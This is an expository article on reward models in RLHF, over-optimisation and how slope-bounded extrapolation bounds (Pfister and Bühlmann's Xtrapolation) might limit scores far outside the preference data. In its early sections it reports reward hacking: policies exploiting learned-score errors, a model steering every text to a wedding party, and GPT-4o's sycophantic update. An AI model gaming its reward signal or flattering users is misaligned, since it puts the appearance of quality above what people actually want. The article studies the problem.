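# Slope-bounded extrapolation and reward models: can it limit scores far outside the preference data?

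## Reward models, preference data and over-optimisation

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to the output of another AI system, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. To train it, developers have people pick the better of two answers to the same question, then adjust the network until the answers people picked tend to get the higher scores. Developers then train a second model, the policy, to produce answers that score highly. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard way of fitting language models to human preferences.

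A reward model gives a score to any text, including text very unlike anything that people compared. During training, a policy tends to drift towards text whose score is too high. Niklas Pfister and Peter Bühlmann have derived lower and upper limits for a function outside its data, assuming it is nowhere steeper there than within the data. If a reward model and the human preferences it models both met that assumption, the gap between them could grow only at a limited rate with distance from the data.

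### From comparisons to a score

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, is a well-documented example of the procedure. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give 36 comparisons. The data for the reward model covered 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the labels contain a good deal of noise or honest disagreement.

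To build the network itself, developers usually take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small linear layer that outputs one number. The link from that number to human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, each item has a hidden strength p > 0, and the chance that a judge prefers a to b is p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). Write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = eʳ, divide top and bottom by p(a), and the formula becomes

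$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) for each pair. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer is two points ahead and 2.13 if it is two points behind, in which case training adjusts the network's weights to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The loss includes only answers that somebody compared, so the scores of all other answers depend on how the network happens to generalise.

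The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the result. Ouyang and colleagues chose the constant so that the contractors' written answers had an average score of zero.

The *learned score* is the number the reward model gives an output, and anyone who has the network can compute it for any output. The *true preference* is the unknown function of human judgement that the learned score approximates, and we can only sample it by asking people. The *error* is the learned score minus the true preference, so it is positive where the reward model scores an output too high. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses the same sign, while Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, subtract the learned score from the true preference. An error does damage when it differs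 between outputs. Wahi points out that even a large error is harmless if it is the same for every output, because the learned score and the true preference then rank all outputs identically, and optimising one optimises the other.

### Optimising a policy against the score

The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from a model, scores them all and keeps the top one, without changing the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

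Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the policy as it stood before this stage. In place of the learned score alone, the policy receives

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy, π_ref the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. Its unit is the nat. Best-of-n sampling moves the distribution too, by at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats, which comes to 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

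### Support

The *support* of the preference data is the region of outputs from which the data came. In probability theory, the word usually means everything with a probability above zero. That definition is useless for a language model because its last step, the softmax function, produces only positive probabilities, so every possible string of words, including gibberish, gets some probability. Wahi points out that a string can have positive probability and still be too unlikely to appear in any realistic number of samples. For example, a string with a probability of one in a trillion has about one chance in five million of appearing among 200,000 sampled answers, the most that 100,000 comparisons can contain.

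For practical purposes, the support of the preference data is therefore a region around the answers people compared, and it depends on which model wrote them. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons involved answers from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) explains that once optimisation starts, the policy writes different answers, and the reward model has to score a kind of text absent from its training data.

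The KL penalty discourages this drift but does not prevent it, because it measures the average difference in log-probability between the policy and the reference model, not distance from the data. A policy could copy the reference model 99% of the time and otherwise print one fixed string to which the reference model gives a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰. Its KL divergence would be only 0.94 nats, about the same as that of best-of-6 sampling. With β at 0.0001, the value Wolf and colleagues used, the penalty for printing the string would be about 0.01 points of score. If the reward model overrated the string by even a tenth of a point, the penalty would be too small to stop the policy from printing it.

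### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is training in which the learned score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Lambert notes that this differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of the task it trained on, whereas an over-optimised policy gets better at earning the learned score, even on new prompts. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports an early case at OpenAI, in which Paul Christiano's team optimised a GPT model too far against a reward model for positive sentiment, and the policy steered every text towards a wedding party, whatever the prompt.

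*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of over-optimisation. Tracking true quality through a long optimisation run would take an enormous number of human judgements, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold reward model*, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, holding back a tenth for testing. They then optimised policies against the small models and recorded the gold score at each stage. Because both models can score any text, the small model's error relative to the gold model can be measured directly.

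The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's gold score set to zero, two curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty strength above). α gives the early gain per unit of d, and β controls the decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its advance prediction at n = 60,000.

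Performance improved smoothly with reward model size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, while β shrank as the reward model grew, which moves the peak to a higher KL divergence and a higher gold score. More comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. Policy size mattered surprisingly little, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given KL divergence, so it acted like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

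Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to outputs leaving the reward model's training distribution. They reason that if the learned score were the true preference plus independent, well-behaved noise, picking high scores would partly mean picking lucky noise, which would make the gains smaller than predicted but would not turn them into losses. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may score length itself, and continue to do so past the point where extra words help. They expected this explanation to hold but did not measure it. Wahi cautions that a reward model can also be badly wrong close to the starting point, and that optimisation can exploit that error without moving far from it.

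Another limitation of the gold-model design is that it measures how far a reward model departs from its labels, but not how far those labels depart from what people want. If a human judge prefers an answer that only looks right, a gold model won't detect the error.

### What later work confirmed and changed

The 2022 experiments used only models from the GPT-3 family, but the same rise and fall has since appeared in quite different settings. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on medical questions, using a language model to grade its answers against a written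 list of criteria. They had a stronger model grade the same answers as a check. The stronger model's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%.

Collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retraining the reward model on them brings those answers back inside the support of the preference data. Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of this with small models and a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, most when they kept the old comparisons alongside the new ones. Some still remained after the fourth round in every variant they tried.

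Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold score reached by optimising against each one. The peak gain grew in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since √log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over the whole 500-fold range. For the smallest reward models, a plain log M fits about as well, so the exact form of the law is less certain than the slow growth. If the law holds more widely, collecting more comparisons is a poor way to raise the peak gain, and restrictions on the learned score itself become more interesting.

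In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its offline tests had generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The model was optimised towards a flawed signal, but the failure did not clearly involve extrapolation. If users gave thumbs up to flattery, the error was in the data, and no rule about behaviour outside the data would have corrected it.

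### Slope, and the question it raises

The *slope* of a function is its change in value per unit of movement, so f(x) = 3x has slope 3 everywhere. When a function has several inputs, its slope depends on the direction of movement, and the *directional derivative* is the slope at a point in a chosen direction. For example, f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ − x₂ has slope 3 along the first axis and −1 along the second. A *Lipschitz bound* is a number L such that the function's values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. For sin x, L = 1 is such a bound. The function x² has no Lipschitz bound on the whole line, because its slope, 2x, grows without limit. Between x = −1 and x = 1, however, the slope stays between −2 and 2, and someone who saw only that range could easily mistake 2 for a bound that holds everywhere.

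Distance is less obvious between texts than between numbers, but a reward model turns each text into a long list of numbers before its final layer, and one can measure the distance between these lists.

A reward model has to make some assumption about unseen outputs. In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, the true value of each answer is an independent random draw, so comparisons give no information about answers that nobody compared. A slope limit instead assumes that nearby outputs have similar values, which gives a guarantee that weakens with distance. Suppose people compared answers of 50 to 300 words, each extra word added 0.01 to the learned score, and people stopped caring about length beyond 300 words. A reward model that depends only on length, with a Lipschitz bound of 0.01 per word, cannot jump by 50 points at word 301. But it can keep climbing at the old rate, and at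 2,000 words its score may be 17 points higher than at 300. With that lead, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people would almost certainly choose the longer answer. A slope limit may therefore only slow the growth of scores where nobody has compared outputs, rather than stop it.

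## How slope bounds limit a function outside its data

The limits come from a statistical framework that Pfister and Bühlmann set out in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024; final version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026). The framework is for regression, the task of estimating how an outcome depends on some inputs. A statistician who assumes a formula for that dependence, such as a straight line, can extrapolate by extending the fitted line, but a line that fits the data well can still be badly wrong outside them. Nonparametric methods, such as random forests and neural networks, assume no formula, so their predictions outside the data are a by-product of how they work. For example, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicts a constant beyond the last data point. Pfister and Bühlmann instead work out which values the function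 could take outside the data, given a limit on its slope.

Suppose that true preference depends only on an answer's length x, measured in hundreds of tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). People have judged answers of up to 1,000 tokens, so the support runs from 0 to 10. On the support, the slope of true preference ranges from −0.1 to 0.4 points per hundred tokens, and true preference is 3 at 1,000 tokens. One such curve is f(x) = 1.5 + 0.4x − 0.025x², which rises to 3.1 at 800 tokens and then dips to 3. Assume for now that we know the function exactly on the support. What could true preference be at 2,000 tokens?

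### What the function means where there are no data

A regression estimates a conditional function, which is a feature, such as the average or median, of the distribution of a response Y at a given input x. For example, Y could be one person's rating of an answer and x the answer's length. The joint distribution of inputs and responses determines the conditional distribution only for inputs within the support. At 2,000 tokens, which is outside the support, the average rating is therefore undefined, not just unknown. One statistician could set it at 2 and another at 200, and both would predict the same data, however much they collected.

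Pfister and Bühlmann get round this with a Markov kernel, a rule Q that assigns a probability distribution of responses to every input in some domain 𝒳, including inputs that never occur in the data. They picture the data as arising in two steps: draw an input x from its distribution P_X, then draw a response from Q(x, ·). In symbols, for any set B of responses,

$$P(Y \in B) = \int_{\mathcal{X}} Q(x,B)\,P_X(dx), \qquad f(x) = \int y\,Q(x,dy).$$

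The left-hand equation ties the kernel to the data, and the right-hand one defines the average response f(x) at every point of the domain. In the example, Q(20, ·) is the distribution of ratings that people would give to 2,000-token answers if shown them. This definition makes the question meaningful but doesn't answer it, because many kernels agree on the support and differ everywhere else.

The two steps need not match any causal mechanism. Answers written at 2,000 tokens may have a different average rating from short answers padded to that length. Estimating the effect of padding requires a causal model, and Pfister and Bühlmann show how to combine one with their framework. The slope assumption then applies to the causal curve, which gives the average response when someone sets the input to x.

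### The derivative-extrapolating assumption

Write 𝒟 for the support and D_v f(x) for the directional derivative of f at x in direction v, where v has length one. The derivative-extrapolating assumption, in its first-order form, is that f has continuous slopes and that for every direction v

$$\inf_{x\in\mathcal{X}} D_v f(x) = \inf_{z\in\mathcal{D}} D_v f(z) \quad\text{and}\quad \sup_{x\in\mathcal{X}} D_v f(x) = \sup_{z\in\mathcal{D}} D_v f(z).$$

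Here inf and sup are the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound, which for most purposes are the minimum and maximum. In each direction, the slope everywhere in the domain stays within the range seen in that direction on the support. The example lies on a line, which has two directions. Its slopes run from −0.1 to 0.4 towards longer answers and from −0.4 to 0.1 towards shorter ones.

Pfister and Bühlmann compare this to a Bayesian prior. Someone who believed in advance that the slopes had fixed but unknown limits could estimate those limits from the data and apply them everywhere.

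Whether the assumption holds depends on both the function and the support of the data. For example, sin x satisfies it if the data run from 0 to π, because every slope from −1 to 1 occurs there. If the data run only from 0 to 1, the assumption fails, because the slopes there lie between 0.54 and 1 and sin x has lower slopes elsewhere. When the support covers the whole domain, the assumption requires only ordinary smoothness.

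A function can break the assumption by becoming flatter than it is anywhere in the data, as well as by becoming steeper, so "nowhere steeper than in the data" is an incomplete summary. For example, the natural logarithm, a standard model of diminishing returns, has slope 1/x. If it is observed from x = 1 to x = 10, the observed slopes run from 0.1 to 1, but at x = 20 the slope is 0.05. Under the assumption, the function would reach at least 2.3 + 10 × 0.1 = 3.3 at x = 20, but it reaches only 3.0. If people value extra length less and less, the assumption can therefore fail unless the data include some answers so long that further length adds nothing. The length example meets that condition because its slopes pass through zero.

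### Deriving the first-order bounds

Pick an anchor x₀ in the support and a target x anywhere in the domain, and let v be the direction from x₀ to x. Taylor's theorem, which at first order is the mean value theorem, guarantees a point ξ on the line between them such that

$$f(x) = f(x_0) + \|x-x_0\|\, D_v f(\xi),$$

provided that the line stays inside the domain. We know the anchor's value and the distance. The slope at ξ is the only unknown, because ξ may lie outside the support, and the assumption confines that slope to the range seen in direction v. Each anchor therefore gives a lower and an upper limit for f(x). Since all of these limits hold at once, the best ones are the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit:

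$$B^{\text{lo}}(x) = \sup_{x_0\in\mathcal{D}} \Big[ f(x_0) + \|x-x_0\| \inf_{z\in\mathcal{D}} D_v f(z) \Big],$$

$$B^{\text{up}}(x) = \inf_{x_0\in\mathcal{D}} \Big[ f(x_0) + \|x-x_0\| \sup_{z\in\mathcal{D}} D_v f(z) \Big].$$

These are the first-order extrapolation bounds. For an answer of 2,000 tokens, with the anchor at 1,000, the lower limit is 3 − 10 × 0.1 = 2 and the upper limit is 3 + 10 × 0.4 = 7. An anchor at 500 tokens, where the curve above has the value 2.875, gives looser limits of 1.375 and 8.875, because it allows for extreme slopes between 500 and 1,000 tokens, where we know the function. When the support is a single interval, the anchor at its nearest edge always gives the tightest limits.

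The gap between the bounds grows without limit, by 0.5 points for every hundred tokens past the edge of the data. It is 5 points at 2,000 tokens and 20 points at 5,000.

Data on both sides of a gap can narrow the bounds considerably. Suppose people had also judged answers of 3,000 to 4,000 tokens, with slopes in the same range and a value of 8 at 3,000. True preference at 2,000 tokens would then have to lie between 4 and 9, and combining this with the earlier limits leaves 4 to 7. If the value at 3,000 were 11 instead, the function must have climbed from 3 at the maximum rate all the way. Both bounds at 2,000 tokens would then be 7, so the slope assumption would determine true preference exactly at that length, even though nobody had judged answers that long.

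### Why the bounds hold and when they are tight

Any function that agrees with f on the support, and whose slopes stay within the ranges seen there, lies between the bounds everywhere. This is the first part of Theorem 1, and the derivation above is essentially its proof.

Part two concerns tightness and requires a closed and bounded domain. It gives functions that obey the slope limits and come arbitrarily close to either bound over the whole domain at once. In the example, such a function could turn sharply upwards within one token of the edge and then climb at 0.4 per hundred tokens, which would bring it to at least 6.997 at 2,000 tokens. Lowering the ceiling of 7 would therefore require further assumptions. Pfister and Bühlmann call part two a "partial converse". Their approximating functions come arbitrarily close to f on the support but need not equal it there.

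The two bounds are equal on the support. If x is in the support, it can serve as its own anchor at distance zero, so both formulas return f(x). No other anchor can give a tighter bound without contradicting part one. The bounds separate only outside the support, so the method can be used without first working out where the support ends.

That argument relies on the assumption, which the data can sometimes disprove when the support has a gap. Suppose the value were 3 at 1,000 tokens and 15 at 3,000. A function that never climbs faster than 0.4 per hundred tokens could reach only 11 at 3,000. At 2,000 tokens, the lower bound would be 11 and the upper bound 7, so no value could satisfy both. Pfister and Bühlmann describe conditions like theirs as uncheckable, which is right in the sense that no data from the support can confirm them. If the support has no gap, the data can't refute them either.

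### Using curvature as well

The same construction works with higher derivatives. The second-order version limits curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, and uses the anchor's own slope as well as its value. Its upper bound is

$$\inf_{x_0\in\mathcal{D}} \Big[ f(x_0) + \|x-x_0\|\,D_v f(x_0) + \tfrac12\|x-x_0\|^2 \sup_{z\in\mathcal{D}} D_v^2 f(z) \Big],$$

and the lower bound swaps inf and sup. This version makes use of a fact that the first-order bounds ignore, namely which way the function was heading at the edge of the data. The first-order ceiling starts climbing at 0.4 straight after 1,000 tokens even if true preference was falling there.

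The curve 1.5 + 0.4x − 0.025x² has a second derivative of −0.05 everywhere and a slope of −0.1 at 1,000 tokens, so both second-order bounds at 2,000 tokens equal 3 − 1 − 2.5 = −0.5. The first-order bounds for the same curve are 2 and 7, which rule that value out. They conflict because the second-order bounds assume that the curvature stays within its observed range, while the first-order bounds assume this of the slope. If the curvature stays constant, the slope at 2,000 tokens is −0.6, six times as steep as the steepest fall in the data. If the slope stays within its old range, the curve has to stop bending downward. Data from below 1,000 tokens can't settle which of these happens, so choosing the order of the bounds is an assumption about how the curve behaves beyond the data.

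Second-order bounds also eventually spread faster than first-order bounds, because their width grows with the square of the distance from the data. If the second derivative ranged from −0.08 to −0.03, the width would be 2.5 points at 2,000 tokens, half the first-order width. At 4,000 tokens it would be 22.5 points, compared with a first-order width of 15.

Part two of Theorem 1, as posted in 2024, covers every order, but it can fail for second-order bounds when the support has a gap. Inside the gap, the upper bound is the lower of two parabolas, one from each side. It can have a sharp peak where they cross, which no function with limited curvature can follow closely, so the bounds there are valid but looser than necessary. First-order bounds don't have this problem, because limits on slope allow corners.

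### The classical Lipschitz extension

The idea of extending a function by limiting its slope is much older. McShane (1934), in *Extension of range of functions*, and independently Hassler Whitney, showed that a function with a Lipschitz bound L on part of a space extends to the whole space with the same L. Petrakis (2018), in *McShane-Whitney extensions in constructive analysis*, goes through the classical argument. An extension must stay within L times the distance of every known value, so each known point a confines the value at x to an interval around f(a). The triangle inequality guarantees that all these intervals overlap. Their common part runs from

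$$\sup_{a\in\mathcal{D}} \big[f(a) - L\,d(x,a)\big] \quad\text{to}\quad \inf_{a\in\mathcal{D}} \big[f(a) + L\,d(x,a)\big],$$

where d is the distance. McShane and Whitney noticed that taking the lowest value at every point gives a function that again has Lipschitz bound L, and so does taking the highest.

In the length example, the largest slope in either direction is 0.4, so L is 0.4 and the Lipschitz limits at 2,000 tokens are 3 − 4 = −1 and 3 + 4 = 7. The directional limits are 2 and 7, which narrows the range from 8 points to 5. The lower limit rises because the Lipschitz bound lets true preference fall at a slope of 0.4, although within the data it never fell faster than 0.1. The upper limit stays the same because the steepest slope in the data was upward. If true preference had fallen faster than it rose, the directional version would have reduced the upper limit and left the lower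 one unchanged.

With several inputs, the gain from using directional bounds can be much larger. For example, if a second input, the number of headings, has no effect on true preference, the Lipschitz limits still widen as headings increase, because L applies equally in all directions. The directional bounds don't widen, because every slope in that direction is zero. Counting headings in tens can also change the Lipschitz limits by changing distances, but it doesn't affect the directional bounds, because the changes in distance and slope cancel out. Any other rescaling or rotation of the inputs also leaves the directional bounds unchanged, but a curved transformation, such as replacing length with its logarithm, can change them.

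The logarithm example shows that this gain has a drawback. With L = 1, the Lipschitz limits for ln x at 20 are −7.7 and 12.3. This range is so wide that it is nearly useless, but it contains the true value of 3.0, which the directional floor of 3.3 excludes. A Lipschitz bound only limits how steep a function can be, so a function that flattens out can't violate it. Even this weaker condition may not hold far from the data. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) uses a Lipschitz restriction to bound the effects of treatment levels outside the observed range, but cautions that the restriction may be hard to justify over the full range.

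Mathematicians have also studied distances that depend on direction, as when walking uphill takes longer than walking down. *Functional analysis in asymmetric normed spaces* (2010) describes functions whose increase from one point to another is at most L times such a distance. McShane's formula works for these functions with almost no change, as *Asymmetric free spaces and canonical asymmetrizations* (2020) points out. In the length example, if the distance is 0.4 for every hundred tokens added and 0.1 for every hundred removed, the asymmetric formula with L = 1 gives exactly the first-order extrapolation bounds. Pfister and Bühlmann add a way to estimate these direction-dependent limits from the data, and build statistical inference around them.

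### A single prediction, an interval and a score

For a single prediction, one can take the midpoint of the bounds, which is 4.5 at 2,000 tokens. Pfister and Bühlmann show that the midpoint minimises the worst-case expected squared error. The expected squared error is the variance of the responses, which no prediction can reduce, plus the squared distance from the prediction to the true average. If the true average may lie anywhere between 2 and 7, a prediction of 4.5 is at most 2.5 away, which adds at most 6.25 to the error. Any other prediction is more than 2.5 from one of the bounds, and by Theorem 1 the true average could lie arbitrarily close to either bound. A random forest that still predicted 3 could be 4 points too low, which would add 16.

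This guarantee is about accuracy, and optimising the midpoint would be risky. Past the edge of the data, the midpoint rises by 0.15 points per hundred tokens, halfway between the slope bounds of −0.1 and 0.4, even if true preference was already falling at the edge. A policy rewarded with the midpoint would get a higher reward for every extra token.

The framework also gives intervals for the ratings of individual responses. It estimates the 10th and 90th percentiles of the ratings as functions of length. The interval runs from the lower extrapolation bound of the 10th-percentile curve to the upper extrapolation bound of the 90th-percentile curve. If both curves satisfy the derivative-extrapolating assumption, a new response's rating falls in this interval with probability at least 80%, inside or outside the support. The interval may be wider than necessary outside the support, which Pfister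 and Bühlmann regard as an advantage because it protects people who extrapolate without realising it.

To measure how much a given prediction depends on extrapolation, they divide the width of the bounds by the typical size of the noise:

$$S(x) = \frac{B^{\text{up}}(x) - B^{\text{lo}}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big]}}.$$

This extrapolation score is zero wherever the bounds meet. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by 1 point, the score reaches 1 at 1,200 tokens and 5 at 2,000 tokens. Above 1, the uncertainty from extrapolation is larger than the noise in a single rating. The score can be more informative than distance from the nearest data point. For example, an answer with far more headings than any in the data would be far from every data point, but its score would stay at zero if headings made no difference within the data.

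### Estimating the bounds from a sample

In practice we have n noisy observations and an estimate f̂ of the function, where the derivation assumed exact knowledge. The natural approach is to put the estimate into the formulas and search only over the sample points X₁, …, Xₙ. Write ∇f̂ for the gradient, the list of slopes along each input. The first-order upper bound becomes

$$\hat B^{\text{up}}(x) = \min_{i}\Big[\hat f(X_i) + \max_{k}\; \nabla \hat f(X_k)\cdot(x-X_i)\Big],$$

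where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The lower bound swaps min and max. One gradient per sample point is enough, because the dot product gives the slope in any direction, so with d inputs the calculation needs nd slopes instead of one for each of the n² pairs of points.

Searching only the sample causes two errors that pull in opposite directions. The sample may lack the best anchor, which makes the interval too wide, and it may miss the steepest stretch of the function, which makes the interval too narrow. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which both errors vanish as the sample grows:

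- The domain is closed and bounded, and the true function has one more continuous derivative than the order of the bounds (two for first-order bounds).
- The estimate and its derivatives, up to the order of the bounds, converge to the true ones everywhere on the support at once.
- The samples fill the support, so that the largest distance from any point of the support to its nearest sample shrinks to zero.

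The estimated bounds at each target then converge to the true ones. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the last condition becomes very hard to meet as the number of inputs grows. With ten inputs that vary independently between 0 and 1, it takes more than nine million samples to have a sample within 0.1 of every point.

Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, point out that guarantees of this kind usually assume a fixed, bounded support, and also that either the distribution is known exactly or the sample grows without limit. In many applications the observed range expands as data accumulate, so they define extrapolation relative to the current sample. Their method rescales the input and the response so that, for a broad class of models, the relation between them is nearly linear at the edge of the data, and then extends that relation. They prove that the relative error approaches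 zero as the edge moves outwards. The method produces a single extended curve rather than upper and lower bounds, and it depends on how extreme values are distributed rather than on a range of slopes.

Choosing the best anchor from noisy estimates also tends to make the interval too narrow, because the search favours anchors whose values are overestimated when computing the lower bound and underestimated when computing the upper bound. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* avoids this by fixing a single anchor for each target. The resulting interval is valid, but usually wider than one found by searching over all anchors.

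### Why not differentiate the neural network?

Software can compute a neural network's slopes exactly, but Pfister and Bühlmann advise against using them when the estimate is a network, because its derivatives are poorly behaved without extra regularisation, meaning penalties or constraints that keep the fitted function smooth. An estimate can be very close to a function in value but far from it in slope. For example, adding the ripple 0.01 sin(100x) to the length curve changes no value by more than 0.01, a difference that no realistic amount of preference data would reveal. But the ripple's slope swings between −1 and 1, so the slopes of the sum run from about −1.1 to 1.4, and the bounds at 2,000 tokens widen from 2 and 7 to about −8 and 17.

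A random forest has the opposite defect. Its predictions are constant except where they jump, so their slope is zero everywhere but at the jumps, where it is undefined. Differentiating the forest would therefore suggest that its predictions never change.

A reward model's score can closely match true preference throughout the region covered by the preference data even when their slopes differ widely. A policy can exploit small, rapid variations in the learned score, but these variations are weak evidence of how steeply human judgement changes.

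### The Xtrapolation procedure

Pfister and Bühlmann's solution, Xtrapolation, uses only the estimate's predictions at the sample points. These can come from any regression method, including a neural network. Xtrapolation then estimates slopes from the predictions, one input at a time.

Xtrapolation begins by growing a random forest. For first-order bounds, it fits a quadratic curve in the chosen input to each candidate group and picks the split that leaves the smallest squared errors around the curves, whereas an ordinary regression tree fits a constant to each group. Points that often end up in the same group therefore lie on roughly the same curve, and they receive large weights for one another. Weighting points by distance is more common, but it can work poorly with many inputs and requires careful tuning of how quickly the weights fall off.

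The procedure next fits a local polynomial, here a quadratic, around each sample point, using the forest's weights. Its linear coefficient is the estimated slope at that point. An optional penalty pulls each slope towards the average of its neighbours, which suppresses ripples like the one above. The procedure sets the strength of the smoothing by cross-validation, which tests each setting on held-out points. Among settings that perform about equally well, it chooses the smoothest.

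The estimated slopes then go into the plug-in formulas. This is slow with many samples and targets, so Xtrapolation can limit the search to nearby anchors, measuring nearness mainly in directions where the slopes vary. A distant anchor is still useful if the slope hardly changes between it and the target. Categorical inputs, such as the language of an answer, need separate treatment. The method can compare inputs within a category but can't extrapolate to a new one.

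When there are several inputs, Xtrapolation computes only first-order bounds. Higher-order bounds would require a separate forest for each of n directions, which takes too long, so Pfister and Bühlmann offer them only for a single input. They support the slope estimates with heuristic arguments and experiments instead of a detailed statistical analysis. Theorem 2 assumes that the slope estimates converge, but there is no proof that the forest-and-polynomial step produces estimates that do.

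Because the slopes come from a separate fit, the estimated lower bound is sometimes above the upper one, and Xtrapolation then replaces both with their average. This is sensible when the cause is a small estimation error, but the bounds can also cross because the assumption itself fails. In the example where true preference was 3 at 1,000 tokens and 15 at 3,000, the lower bound at 2,000 tokens was 11 and the upper bound was 7. Xtrapolation would set both to 9 and give an extrapolation score of zero, the same score as for a point inside the data. Anyone using the method on data with gaps should therefore check the bounds before they are averaged.

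## Tests of the bounds on simulated and real data

Pfister and Bühlmann tested extrapolation bounds on simulated data and on held-out parts of real data. The bounds can fail in two ways. Xtrapolation may estimate them badly from a noisy sample, or the function may break the derivative-extrapolating assumption, in which case it can fall outside even perfectly estimated bounds. A simulation whose function satisfies the assumption can reveal only estimation errors. Real data can reveal both kinds of failure if the tester hides part of the range and then checks the bounds against it.

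### Simulations that satisfy the assumption

Pfister and Bühlmann simulated inputs between −2 and 2 in each of 2 or 8 dimensions. They cut every axis into four equal intervals, removed one interval at random from each axis, and drew the data uniformly from what remained. The response depends only on the first input and is continuous and piecewise linear, with one segment per interval. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a tenth of the function's standard deviation. To guarantee that the assumption held, they drew random slopes for the three observed intervals and copied one of them into the missing interval. They generated 50 datasets for each combination of dimension and sample size, with sample sizes between 100 and 1,600. They fitted a random forest, a support vector regression, a neural network and a linear regression to each dataset, then applied Xtrapolation to each fit.

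They measured estimation error against the bounds that the true function would give at the same sample points, which leaves out any error from having too few anchors. As the samples grew, the error shrank both inside and outside the support for the forest, the support vector regression and the network. It did not shrink for linear regression, because a linear model can't fit a nonlinear function and so gives Xtrapolation the wrong values.

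Results in eight dimensions were only slightly worse than in two, which Pfister and Bühlmann credit to a screening step that discards inputs that seem unimportant before the flexible methods run. This is less impressive than it sounds, because seven of the eight inputs are irrelevant and can be screened out. None of the simulations uses a function that depends on all eight inputs.

To test prediction outside the support, they used the two-dimensional datasets with 1,600 observations. In 22 of the 50 datasets, the upper and lower bounds almost coincided, so the assumption determined the function even where there were no data. This happens when the missing interval lies between observed ones and the function has its steepest or lowest slope there. In the other 28, a range of values remained possible. The accuracy of the plain regressions outside the support depended on the method, but these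 differences disappeared when the midpoint of the bounds replaced the regression's prediction. They measured worst-case error, which the midpoint minimises by design, so the agreement between methods is more informative than the low error.

The last simulation tested the extrapolation score, the width of the bounds divided by the noise. For each dataset, Pfister and Bühlmann took 200 new points inside the support and 200 outside, ranked them from least to most extrapolation, and tracked the error of the midpoint of the bounds as they moved down the ranking. When they ranked points by distance to the nearest observation, the error rose sharply after the first 50%, where the outside points begin. When they ranked by extrapolation score, the error rose only after about 75%.

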